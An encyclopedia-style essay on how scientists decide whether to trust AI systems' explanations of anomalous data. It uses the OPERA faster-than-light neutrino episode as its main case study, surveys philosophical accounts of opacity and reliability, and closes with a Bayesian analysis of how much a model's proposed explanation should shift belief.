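# Epistemic trust in AI scientific instruments: how researchers decide whether to accept a model's explanation of anomalous data

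## Anomalies, explanations and instruments

Epistemic trust in AI scientific instruments is the confidence that researchers place in artificial intelligence systems as sources of knowledge. Scientists use these systems to measure quantities, sort observations and interpret results, and increasingly to explain why a set of data looks wrong. An explanation is an account of why the data look as they do, usually one that names a mechanism, whereas a prediction only describes what the data will be. Deciding whether to accept an AI system's explanation is a new version of the old problem of when to believe an instrument, and scientists had practical answers to that problem long before language models existed.

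### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly is a result that departs from what researchers expect, given the accepted theory or the known behaviour of the apparatus. Cleland and Rimmer (2022), in *Ammonia and Phosphine in the Clouds of Venus as Potentially Biological Anomalies*, distinguish anomalies from failed predictions. Predictions often fail, and scientists usually blame a missing control or poorly understood conditions, whereas an anomaly may contradict no prediction at all. Whether researchers notice an anomaly depends on their background beliefs as well as on the data. Several of Europe's best astronomers had catalogued Uranus as a star before William Herschel noticed in 1781 that it was a disc and that it moved. Herschel was not testing a hypothesis about it, and he took it for a comet. His colleagues then confirmed his observations with the same telescopes through which they had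 earlier recorded a star. Cleland and Rimmer think they had most likely made that mistake because everyone believed no planet lay beyond Saturn.

Events are anomalous when they occur at a rate the theory doesn't predict, have unexpected properties, or are of a kind the theory doesn't allow for. Rare events are not necessarily anomalous. *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in physics (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of merging black holes, whose signals are rare but turn up about as often as theory predicts, so each one is a success for the theory. The distinction matters in practice because some machine-learning work uses "anomaly detection" to mean only a search for rare data points.

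Researchers also have to exclude chance. Particle physicists ask for an effect of five standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about three times in ten million. The pentaquark, a new particle claimed in 2003, helps explain why the threshold is so strict. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that the claim reached 4.6 standard deviations and then failed to replicate.

Researchers consider three kinds of explanation for an effect that survives this test. It may be an artefact of the apparatus, sample handling or analysis. It may be a known effect that someone overlooked. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced traces of gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal turned out to come from dust in our own galaxy. Or it may be a new phenomenon. In 1998 two teams that had set out to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing found that it was speeding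 up, and physicists accepted this only after a long search for errors from calibration, dust and data selection.

An anomaly may be an instrument artefact, a known phenomenon or something new, and all three explanations can stay open for years. Astronomers reported a spectral line of phosphine in the clouds of Venus, where the gas has no known non-living source. According to Cleland and Rimmer, the detection by one of the two telescopes has not held up well, which suggests an artefact. Other researchers attribute the line to sulphur dioxide, a known part of the planet's atmosphere, although the amount required conflicts with other measurements. If phosphine is present above the clouds, its source is either unknown chemistry or unknown life. Settling the matter takes a discriminating test, meaning an observation or experiment for which the rival hypotheses predict different results, rather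 than another reading of the original spectrum.

### The OPERA neutrinos

OPERA was a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Physicists built it to watch neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, change from one type to another. The neutrinos came in a beam from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that the neutrinos were arriving earlier than light would have. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives the lead as 60.7 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 6.9 and a systematic error of 7.4. That meant a speed about 25 parts in a million above the limit set by Einstein's relativity. At a nominal six standard deviations, the result was very unlikely to be a chance fluctuation.

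The measurement needed a distance and a travel time. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, the collaboration's own paper, describe how the team got both. Surveyors fixed the path at 731,278 metres, to within 20 centimetres. Matching GPS receivers and caesium clocks at the two ends kept common time; the Swiss metrology institute had calibrated them, and its German counterpart checked the link again with a portable device. Nobody could time a single neutrino, however, because CERN produced them by firing protons at a target in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, and any proton in a pulse might have been the source. The team therefore added up the recorded shapes of the pulses to get a curve of likely departure times. It then searched for the shift that best fitted this curve to the arrival times of some 15,000 neutrinos. The quantity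 it wanted was

δt = TOF_c − TOF_ν,

the flight time of light minus the flight time of the neutrinos, which is positive if the neutrinos win.

In its internal checks, the team compared day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong pulses with weak ones, and found no significant difference. It also ran the analysis on 100 simulated data sets with an artificial shift built in, and recovered the shift to within 0.3 nanoseconds. These are good tests of a statistical method, but none of them could have exposed a delay that was the same for every neutrino.

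Few physicists believed the result. In *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, a theorist's inside account of the debate, Amelino-Camelia (2012) puts the odds against it at roughly ten thousand to one. Experience with shocking results accounted for perhaps a thousand to one, and conflict with other evidence accounted for the rest. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987, though much lower in energy, had travelled at the speed of light to within one part in a billion. Theorists also argued that faster-than-light neutrinos should shed energy as pairs of electrons and positrons. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) report in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that ICARUS, another detector under the same mountain, looked for such pairs in the same beam and found none. If the theorists were right, any excess speed had to be about a thousand times smaller than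 OPERA's. Physicists therefore had strong grounds for suspecting an error, but this evidence gave them almost no help in finding it. More than 200 papers appeared in six months, and according to Amelino-Camelia, the community had not suspected the fault that eventually emerged.

The critics worried most about the statistical matching of long pulses. CERN addressed this by sending pulses only three nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. The team detected twenty usable neutrinos in the autumn of 2011, and these also arrived early. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, a statement the laboratory updated until June 2012, records that the rerun removed one possible source of error and left the conclusion unchanged. The rerun tested the statistics, but it timed the neutrinos with the same clock, so a fault in the clock would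 have affected both results.

In December 2011 the team remeasured the delay in the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal from the surface to the detector's master clock, and found it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006. By mid-February the team had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light was reaching the device that turned the light pulse into an electrical one, so the device responded late, the underground clock lagged, and every neutrino received a time stamp that was too early. With the cable properly connected, the delay fell back to within two nanoseconds of its old value. The team also found that an oscillator in the master clock ran slightly fast, which caused an error in the opposite direction. After both corrections, δt was 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, so the neutrinos' speed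 was not detectably different from that of light.

*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the cable had been loose during the years when OPERA took its data. It used 306 muons, particles from cosmic-ray showers, that had crossed OPERA horizontally and then passed through a second detector, LVD, about 160 metres further on. Comparing the two detectors' clocks showed that OPERA's was off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, and at no other time in the record. This figure does not depend on the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN. The dates also explain why calibration did not catch the fault. The team had measured the fibre correctly in 2006 and 2007, but the fault began a year later and lasted through all the data in the neutrino analysis.

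Meanwhile ICARUS had timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found a difference of 0.3 nanoseconds from the arrival time expected at the speed of light, with errors of 4.9 and 9.0. CERN called this timing independent of OPERA's, but it was only partly independent, because Antonello and colleagues used the same GPS link between the laboratories. ICARUS did have its own detector and a separately calibrated path for the time signal underground, which was the part of the system where OPERA's trouble lay. A third experiment, Borexino, went further and installed its own link to CERN, which Caccianiga, Cavalcante and colleagues (2012) describe in *GPS-based CERN-LNGS time link for Borexino*. In June 2012 CERN announced that Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA all agreed with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012)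 reports that OPERA's own repeat in May, with improved timing, gave a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, with a systematic error of 3.0.

### How scientists come to believe an instrument

Philosophers have tried to describe in general terms what the OPERA physicists were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out the two best-known accounts, Ian Hacking's and Allan Franklin's.

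Hacking argued that biologists believe what they see through a microscope partly because they can intervene on it. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell expects it to change shape, and seeing the change supports both the observation and the microscope. The OPERA team did something similar when it unscrewed and reseated the optical connector and watched the delay appear and vanish. This was much stronger evidence that the loose cable caused the delay than finding it loose, because a loose cable might have made no difference. Hacking also pointed to agreement between independent instruments. The same small bodies appear in cells under light, electron and acoustic microscopes, and it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different physical processes all produced the same false image.

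Franklin's list is longer because experimenters cannot always intervene, and sometimes only one kind of apparatus exists. It begins with calibration, which means testing an instrument on cases where the right answer is known. A new spectrometer should reproduce the familiar lines of hydrogen before anyone trusts it on an unknown substance. It should also reproduce known artefacts, such as the spectrum of the oil in which a sample sits. Experimenters then try to eliminate every plausible source of error until one explanation is left. Sometimes the pattern of the results is itself a reason to believe them. Galileo's crude telescope might well have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but it was unlikely to produce spots that eclipsed one another and moved like a small planetary system. A well-supported theory of the instrument or the phenomenon also strengthens the case for a result,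 as do statistical arguments.

The encyclopedia entry warns that none of these strategies, alone or in combination, guarantees a correct result, and OPERA is an example. Before the announcement, its physicists had carefully calibrated their equipment, run simulations and eliminated possible sources of error, but they were wrong because one calibration was out of date. Researchers can only eliminate errors that somebody has thought of. Agreement between two measurements is weak evidence if both rely on the same faulty part, as happened in the November rerun. The strategies also don't specify when to stop checking. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, a philosophical study, treats it as an open question how far researchers can explicitly justify judging one result significant and sending another back for more scrutiny of the equipment.

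*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the same advice for automated laboratories. It recommends positive controls, which test whether a system can produce an expected response at all, along with reference materials and repetition on different equipment. It also recommends keeping anomalies in the record, because an outlier may be an error or the first sign of something new.

### Three things called an AI explanation

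A thermometer or a master clock follows a fixed rule that its makers derived from physics, whereas an AI instrument learns its rule from training data. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that this moves part of the scientist's inference into the instrument, where users often have no access to the training data or the modelling choices. How much they can inspect depends on the kind of output, and "explanation" can refer to at least three kinds.

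**A score with highlighted inputs.** A classifier, a program trained to sort data into categories, scores how unusual an observation is. An attribution method then rates how much each part of the input contributed to that score, often displaying the result as a coloured overlay on an image. A researcher can calibrate the classifier, in the ordinary sense, by running it on known cases, and can alter the highlighted region to see whether the score changes. But the overlay doesn't show what mechanism produced the anomaly. A bright patch may mark a new kind of galaxy or a scratch on the detector, and the researcher has to determine which. Žliobaitė adds that knowing why a model produced an output may do little to show whether the measurement is valid for its intended purpose.

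A language model given a description of the data can offer a hypothesis in words, such as that a loose connector probably delayed the clock. This is a full explanation, and a physicist can derive predictions from it and test them, just as if a colleague had suggested it. But the wording does not reveal whether the data shaped the answer or whether the model would have written much the same about any timing problem. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note that a system able to propose a hundred possible flaws in an analysis can also propose a hundred plausible-looking explanations for any anomaly, and sorting them remains the researcher's job.

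**The report of an AI agent.** An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running code or tools and reading the results before it answers. Its report may describe data it cleaned, models it fitted and alternatives it rejected. If the laboratory keeps the code and logs, a researcher can rerun the work and compare it with the report. This gives the researcher more to inspect than in the other two cases, but the inspection takes more work. The report may omit analyses that the agent tried and dropped. For this reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that an automated system should not silently remove failed experiments and should record the reason for each missing value.

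Given OPERA's neutrino records in October 2011, a classifier might have flagged the early arrivals, a language model might have included a bad connection in a long list of possible causes, and an agent could have repeated the statistical analysis correctly and confirmed the anomaly. None of them could have identified the cause from those records alone, because a constant clock delay and a constant early arrival look identical in them. Distinguishing the two required measuring the delay in the fibre or using muons to check the timing.

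### Reliance, trust and opacity

Reliance means acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude of confidence in a source. Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for agents who can bear responsibility. A physicist with no confidence in a language model may still follow up its suggestion because the check takes ten minutes. Žliobaitė observes that, in practice, scientists' trust in the outputs of learned instruments often rests on institutional reputation, prior use or reported performance, and less on understanding how the instrument reaches its results.

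Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, or accepting any output without the checking the case requires. Accepting an unchecked answer counts even if the answer is right, because it may be right by luck. The amount of checking required depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a hint about where to look next needs far less than a published claim about the speed of light.

A process is epistemically opaque when its users cannot know or check every step that bears on whether its output is justified. OPERA's timing chain was long, and nobody could view all of it at once, but each link had a known function and a delay that a technician could measure, which is how the fault was found. A trained neural network has no comparable parts with known functions that can be checked one by one, and philosophers disagree about whether this should count against believing its output.

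## Philosophical arguments about trusting an instrument that cannot be inspected

### Essential opacity

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a distinction Paul Humphreys drew in 2009 while writing about computer simulations. A process can be opaque to someone merely because they haven't learned how it works, as when a biologist is puzzled by a mass spectrometer but could read the manual or ask an engineer. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if human limits make it impossible for them to know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. He argued that simulations already met this description because they performed too many steps, too quickly, for any individual or group to follow. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes that nobody at all could know completely.

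A sceptic can argue that scientists are justified in believing a result only if somebody can check every step that matters. Nobody can check every step of an essentially opaque process, so on this view nobody is justified in believing what it produces. Humphreys did not draw that conclusion, and Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, counts him among the philosophers who think scientists can justifiably rely on such systems. Requiring scientists to check every step would also rule out most large simulations, which few scientists are willing to give up.

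Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why simulations are the easier case. A simulation solves equations that scientists chose and wrote down, using numerical methods that mathematicians understand, and in principle someone could do the whole calculation by hand. Anyone with access to a deep neural network can read its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and the arithmetic is simple. But nobody can generally translate those weights into rules about galaxies or proteins, so nobody can work out from them where the rules hold and where they fail.

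### Reliability in place of transparency

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts this and looks for the justification outside the algorithm. His position, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. An algorithm can be such a process, and its users can gather evidence of this without inspecting its inner workings. Durán concludes that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. To be reliable, the system must tend to give true or scientifically adequate outputs across an appropriate range of cases, which requires more than a good record to date.

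Users recognise such a system by what Durán calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three groups:

- Technical performance, which includes accuracy and error rates, validation against empirical data, careful handling of the training data, and a history of successful and failed implementations.
- Scientific practice, meaning how well the builders worked accepted concepts, theories and causal structures into the algorithm, and how much relevant expertise they brought to it.
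- Assessment by the scientific community, through replication, debate about the outputs, and checks on whether they fit the established body of knowledge.

Durán insists on more than accuracy because of cases like the face classifier that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of the shape of their mouth. Criminality is partly a matter of law and social circumstance, and the network drew on no criminology. He also thinks that looking inside the network would not have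 helped, because it is circular to defend a classification by citing the features that produced it. This dismissal of transparency seems too quick, since Durán himself concedes in a note that its defenders could use such features to show that the network used nothing scientifically relevant, which would be a good reason to reject its output.

His main positive example is a drug search. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a BenevolentAI system, which links diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph, to look for existing medicines that might help. They picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, and the graph supplied a mechanism: the drug inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Critics warned that it might also block interferon, part of the body's defence against viruses, and leave some patients open to other infections. The BenevolentAI team largely accepted the warning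 about those patients, and further laboratory tests supported its original proposal.

The example shows how the indicators work together, but it also exposes a weakness in Durán's account, because much of the eventual support for baricitinib came from people examining the claim itself. That would have been good support wherever the claim had come from. Durán accepts that when a system analyses data without built-in domain knowledge, the reliability shifts to the human who interprets the output. He also offers no weights for the indicators and no rule for when they conflict, so two careful laboratories could apply his account to the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

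### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in believing that a deep learning model is reliable, but he denies that any of the familiar reasons explains why. He considers the model's past record, the grounds for believing instruments, and the grounds for believing experts.

A model's track record is based on test cases withheld from its training. These normally come from the same source as the training data, and two models that score equally well on them can behave very differently elsewhere, a problem known as underspecification. Many natural phenomena also have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. A test set may therefore include many unusual cases and still miss most of the possible ones. Researchers can't tell from a high score when the model will fail.

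Scientists have better grounds for believing a Geiger counter than a neural network. When an ionising particle passes through the gas in the counter's tube, it frees an electron, which a strong electric field turns into an avalanche of electrons. Under the right conditions this has to happen, and the user need not understand the process to trust the result. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly account for refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before the concept of pH. Duede argues that no comparable physical process guarantees a network's output, which follows from a learned mathematical function. Other instruments, such as simulations, also work by carrying out a procedure, but scientists believe them because they know what principles the procedure applies and when they hold, which they don't know for a network even though they know its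 procedure.

Experts, by contrast, are credible because others can examine their reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can check. Even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can examine them like a proof. Attribution methods only estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and researchers must guess at the reasons from that. Duede concludes that belief in these models needs a new kind of justification, which researchers are still developing by observing the models and experimenting on them.

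Other philosophers reject parts of this. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning depends on theory as other scientific tools do, because any formal method of induction has to start from some concepts or theoretical assumptions. If that is right, researchers can assess those assumptions much as they assess the design of any other method, although this still doesn't tell them what rule the network learned. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that we may rely on some opaque systems as a layperson relies on an expert, which works well enough even though the layperson can't follow the expert's reasoning. Duede can answer that deferring to an expert is sound only if somebody can evaluate the expert's reasons, even if the layperson can't.

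Duede's treatment of instruments is easier to question. A telescope, a camera and a classifier together form a causal chain from a star to a label, so the absence of causation can't be the whole problem. The difficulty is that nobody has a good reason to expect the learned classifier to behave the same way under new conditions. Duede also rules out each familiar ground for trust taken alone, which leaves room for Durán's strategy of combining several.

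### Where opacity does no harm

Duede separately argued in 2023 that a network's opacity matters only in some situations. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they support them with evidence. Where an idea came from normally doesn't affect how well supported it is. So a network's opacity does no harm if the network only suggests where to look and scientists then establish the finding by other means.

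One of his two cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature, but they had no precise conjecture. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements, and its accuracy of about 78 per cent convinced them that a connection existed. They narrowed the search to three quantities by measuring how much each input affected the network's error. From these they defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. After specially constructed counterexamples disproved the first version of the conjecture, they revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be valid however they had arrived at the conjecture.

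The other case concerns predicting where aftershocks will occur. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a network trained on past earthquakes scored 0.85. The gap showed researchers that the theory could be much better. They compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for almost all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these three relevant. In Duede's view, the revised theory is supported by its agreement with physical principles and its own success in prediction, and the network adds no support.

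The knot case makes the point more clearly than the aftershock case, because a proof settles the matter. The three stress quantities explain what the network forecast, but researchers need evidence from real earthquakes to show that they also explain aftershocks. Still, Koskinen accepts Duede's conclusion and criticizes only uses of AI in justification. Peters (2024) goes a little further in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, arguing that even an unsupported speculation can sometimes contribute to justification by connecting separate areas of knowledge so that existing findings become relevant to one another.

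The argument works when a language model suggests that a loose connector caused an anomaly, because a technician can check by measuring the delay. It helps much less when a learned system has already processed the data. In Žliobaitė's account of instruments that learn, training affects which features of the raw data count as signal and which patterns seem to need explaining, before any scientist makes an explicit judgement. Two systems with different training may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Classical measurement theory treats uncertainty as a limit on what scientists may infer from a measurement. With a learned instrument, uncertainty about the training data and modelling choices also affects what counts as a measurement. If such an instrument produced the anomaly, its output is part of the evidence, so researchers can't treat it as a harmless source of ideas.

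Žliobaitė also notes that the people who use learned instruments often did not build them. For example, computer scientists develop many of the models that analyze medical images, and the clinicians who adopt these models may know little about how the models fail outside the setting where they were originally validated. This raises the question of who can vouch for the results.

### Someone who answers for the tool

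Koskinen's argument is about relations between scientists. It builds on what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers of collaborative science accept, and it runs as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they lack the time or the expertise to check.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust someone who can take responsibility for the work.
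3. When the work depends on an instrument, someone trustworthy must understand how the instrument functions, including the choices built into it.
4. Nobody understands an essentially opaque AI system in this way, and the system can't take responsibility for itself.

Scientists who depend on such a system therefore have no good grounds for trusting anyone to answer for it. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why this kind of science is acceptable, though she doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using AI.

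Scientific trust has a moral side. Scientists count on their colleagues not to fabricate data or work carelessly, and to make acceptable choices when values and risks conflict. With an ordinary instrument, they extend this trust to its makers, as people crossing a bridge trust the engineers. Koskinen thinks Durán's earlier work on computational reliabilism describes well what scientists do with opaque systems, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

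Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. Classifiers labelled scenes containing the patch as a toaster, and it isn't entirely clear why. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, so less obvious mistakes are more worrying. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes the characteristic errors of generative models as incorrect but superficially plausible. Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system might together form a single responsible agent. Some accounts require the human to monitor the whole process, which is impossible when the system is opaque. Others drop this requirement, but then the scientist can no longer step back and explain the process to colleagues.

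Peters rejects the claim that responsibility requires full understanding. Parents take responsibility for a three-year-old whose brain is more complex than any AI system and whose behaviour they often can't explain. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if full understanding were necessary, no researcher could be responsible for their own conclusions. Peters requires only that the responsible person can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He adds that Koskinen's stricter condition would let developers disclaim responsibility for a system by pointing out that it was opaque.

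The comparison with parents is weak, because a parent's liability for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. The comparison with researchers' own minds is harder to dismiss, and Koskinen had partly anticipated it. She argues that scientists justify their claims with public reasons that others can scrutinise, rather than with their private thought processes, and that these reasons need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. With an opaque classifier, an approximate reconstruction made afterwards may be all that anyone can offer.

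In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters argues that scientists can trust the developers of an opaque model without full transparency. He gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training on thousands of patients, and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters argues that developers can in principle supply the same three things for a model. For instance, they can mask the highlighted part of an image to see whether performance drops, or check whether different explanation methods pick out the same features. He concludes that scientists can trust developers whose models are accurate, validated by AI experts, designed with scientists in the relevant field, and monitored to keep them reliable, and whose after-the-fact explanations are plausible and faithful enough to the model. He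 admits that current explanation methods may need much improvement, and he leaves scientists and developers to decide what "faithful enough" means in a given study.

Two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons, her training and her record, support believing her about scans like those she has read before. The third, the plaques, is evidence about this patient that a colleague can look at without taking her word for it. A heat map over a scan serves as similar evidence only if the highlighted region means something to a neurologist. If it does, much of the justification comes from the neurologist's knowledge of the disease.

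### AlphaFold2 and tested reliability

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies to Koskinen by presenting AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to the claim that someone must understand the tool. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, often to atomic accuracy even when no similar structure is known. Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires it to be reliable, which researchers can establish by testing. The tests must show convincingly that the system is reliable in the context in question, and researchers whom others can trust must have carried them out properly. Scientists still need to trust the people who did the testing, but those people don't need to know how the network works.

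This answer is strong for protein structures, because decades of experiments have filled a public database with structures to check predictions against, and two researchers who disagree about a prediction can determine the structure in the laboratory. Yet according to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, scientists take most predictions at face value for further modelling, as in drug discovery, and experiments come much later. Zakharova describes three claims that can't all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they are derivable from established principles, and that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. She accepts the first two and rejects the third, arguing that scientific knowledge belongs to the community and need not be in any individual's head. Song (2026) likewise attributes AlphaFold's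 reliability to its predictions' connections with other scientific products and communities, as well as to their match with real proteins.

AlphaFold2 may be a poor guide to whether researchers should trust systems that lack its advantages. It answers one kind of question in a field with many known answers, and it gives predictions, whereas a researcher facing an anomaly wants an explanation. A general-purpose language model may be asked about a faulty clock one day and an odd spectrum the next, and there is no comparable archive of anomalies with confirmed causes to check its answers against.

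*Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) draws a similar division between testing tools and trusting people. It argues that scientists should rely on scientific foundation models, which learn from large bodies of data and serve many different tasks, but reserve trust for people and organisations. The paper contrasts two accounts of trust. On one, a trustworthy person shows goodwill towards those who depend on them. On the other, a trustworthy person only needs to have a commitment and live up to it, as an airline pilot can without any particular feelings about the passengers. The paper's objection to trusting the models is practical, because calling a model trustworthy makes it unclear who is responsible when it is wrong.

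They also point out that many people contribute to a foundation model, including the scientists whose experiments produced its training data and the developers who chose which sources to include. Some of these choices are trade secrets, so a model may be closed to inspection for commercial as well as technical reasons. Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold3's code for six months after releasing the model. Such secrecy is also a problem for Ortmann's position, because outside researchers can't test a system thoroughly without adequate access.

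### Anomalies outside the tested range

Anomalies are a problem for every argument from reliability. Researchers show that a system is reliable by testing it on cases whose answers they know, and its success supports relying on it in similar cases. But they most want its help with anomalies, which are unexpected and so may fall outside the range where it has been shown to work.

Some anomalies have familiar causes, such as bad connections, and a system tested on many past faults might well recognise them. But researchers often can't tell whether an anomaly is of a familiar kind until they know its cause. When neutrinos at OPERA seemed to arrive early, the arrival times alone could not show whether the cause was a clock delay, a routine problem in an unusual place, or a failure of relativity, which no test could have covered.

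When a tool succeeds at one task, people are tempted to assume it will succeed at another. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit, and that AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this. Accepting a language model's explanation of an odd spectrum because the model does well on physics examinations is the same kind of mistake.

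Durán's definition applies only to an appropriate range of cases, and he stresses that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgements. Outside the tested range, someone who accepts Durán's account can still use the other indicators, especially fit with established knowledge and debate among experts. These are good at exposing bad explanations, but they are also biased against correct explanations that are surprising, as the accelerating expansion of the universe was in 1998.

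Ortmann can reply that reliability always has to be shown for a particular context, so tests on ordinary data do not justify relying on a system to explain anomalies. Researchers could try to extend the range of contexts tested by planting faults in data and checking whether the system identifies them. They would learn how well it finds the kinds of fault they thought of planting, but they could not test it on phenomena that nobody has imagined.

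Peters thinks of trust as a matter of degree, so on his view researchers can simply lower their confidence as cases become less like those they have tested. How far to lower it is a question for Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence. He could also point out that human experts are less reliable outside their experience, but experts can usually set out their evidence and reasoning for others to criticise, and these don't become harder to check because the case is new.

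Duede takes this difficulty as another reason to distinguish neural networks from thermometers. Researchers know that mercury will expand at untried temperatures within established limits, but they have no similar assurance about how a learned function will behave on untried inputs. His argument about discovery offers the most practical solution: researchers can treat the system's explanation as a suggestion and look for support elsewhere. This also meets Koskinen's demand for public reasons. At OPERA, the length of the delay in the fibre and the timing of the cosmic-ray muons would have supported the loose-cable explanation whether a technician, a theorist or a language model had suggested it.

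This solution depends on someone being able to carry out a test that distinguishes between the competing explanations. No test has yet settled the question of the phosphine line in the spectrum of Venus. A language model could fluently explain the line by unknown cloud chemistry, but its success with other spectra would be weak grounds for accepting that explanation.

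## How far a model's explanation should change a scientist's mind

A researcher who treats an AI system's explanation as a suggestion still has to decide how much weight to give it. Reading a convincing account of an odd result usually makes her believe that account more, and sometimes it should. She can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how much more to believe it. She treats the model's answer as an event, like an instrument reading, and compares how probable that answer was under each possible cause of the anomaly.

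### Bayes' rule and the model's answer

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the new evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

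or, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it in words, prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the last fraction: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "likelihood" an unfortunate choice of word, because it means how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data and not how probable the hypothesis is. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was.

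In an invented example, a chemist's mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, shows an unexpected peak. She assigns probabilities of 0.70 to an artefact such as contamination, 0.25 to a known reaction with the solvent that her team overlooked, and 0.05 to something new. She shows the data to a language model, which proposes the solvent reaction. Suppose the model would propose it with probability 0.9 if it were the cause, and with probability 0.6 even if it were not, because the reaction is common and fits many unexpected peaks. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her odds for the solvent reaction rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

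An artefact is still the most probable cause, at 0.62. If she accepted the model's explanation now, she would be wrong two times in three. The explanation is weak evidence because the model would propose the reaction with probability 0.6 even if something else were the cause. If that probability were 0.1, the same answer would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise her belief in the reaction to 0.75. She would have learned more if the model had not mentioned the reaction. That happens with probability 0.1 if the reaction is the cause and 0.4 otherwise, so her belief would have dropped to 0.08.

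A likelihood ratio of 1.5 also makes little difference when the odds are long. Amelino-Camelia put the odds against OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos at ten thousand to one, and a ratio of 1.5 would have cut them only to about 6,700 to one.

### What fluency adds

None of these calculations used the quality of the model's prose. The chemist may feel that the explanation is too coherent to be a guess, and she might be right if it came from a human colleague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) cites the philosopher Jonathan Adler's view that people are normally justified in believing an informant because the best explanation of his statement is usually that he believes it for responsible reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) observes that people have long taken a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding. If a system can produce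 fluent explanations without the competence they normally indicate, fluency may systematically mislead people.

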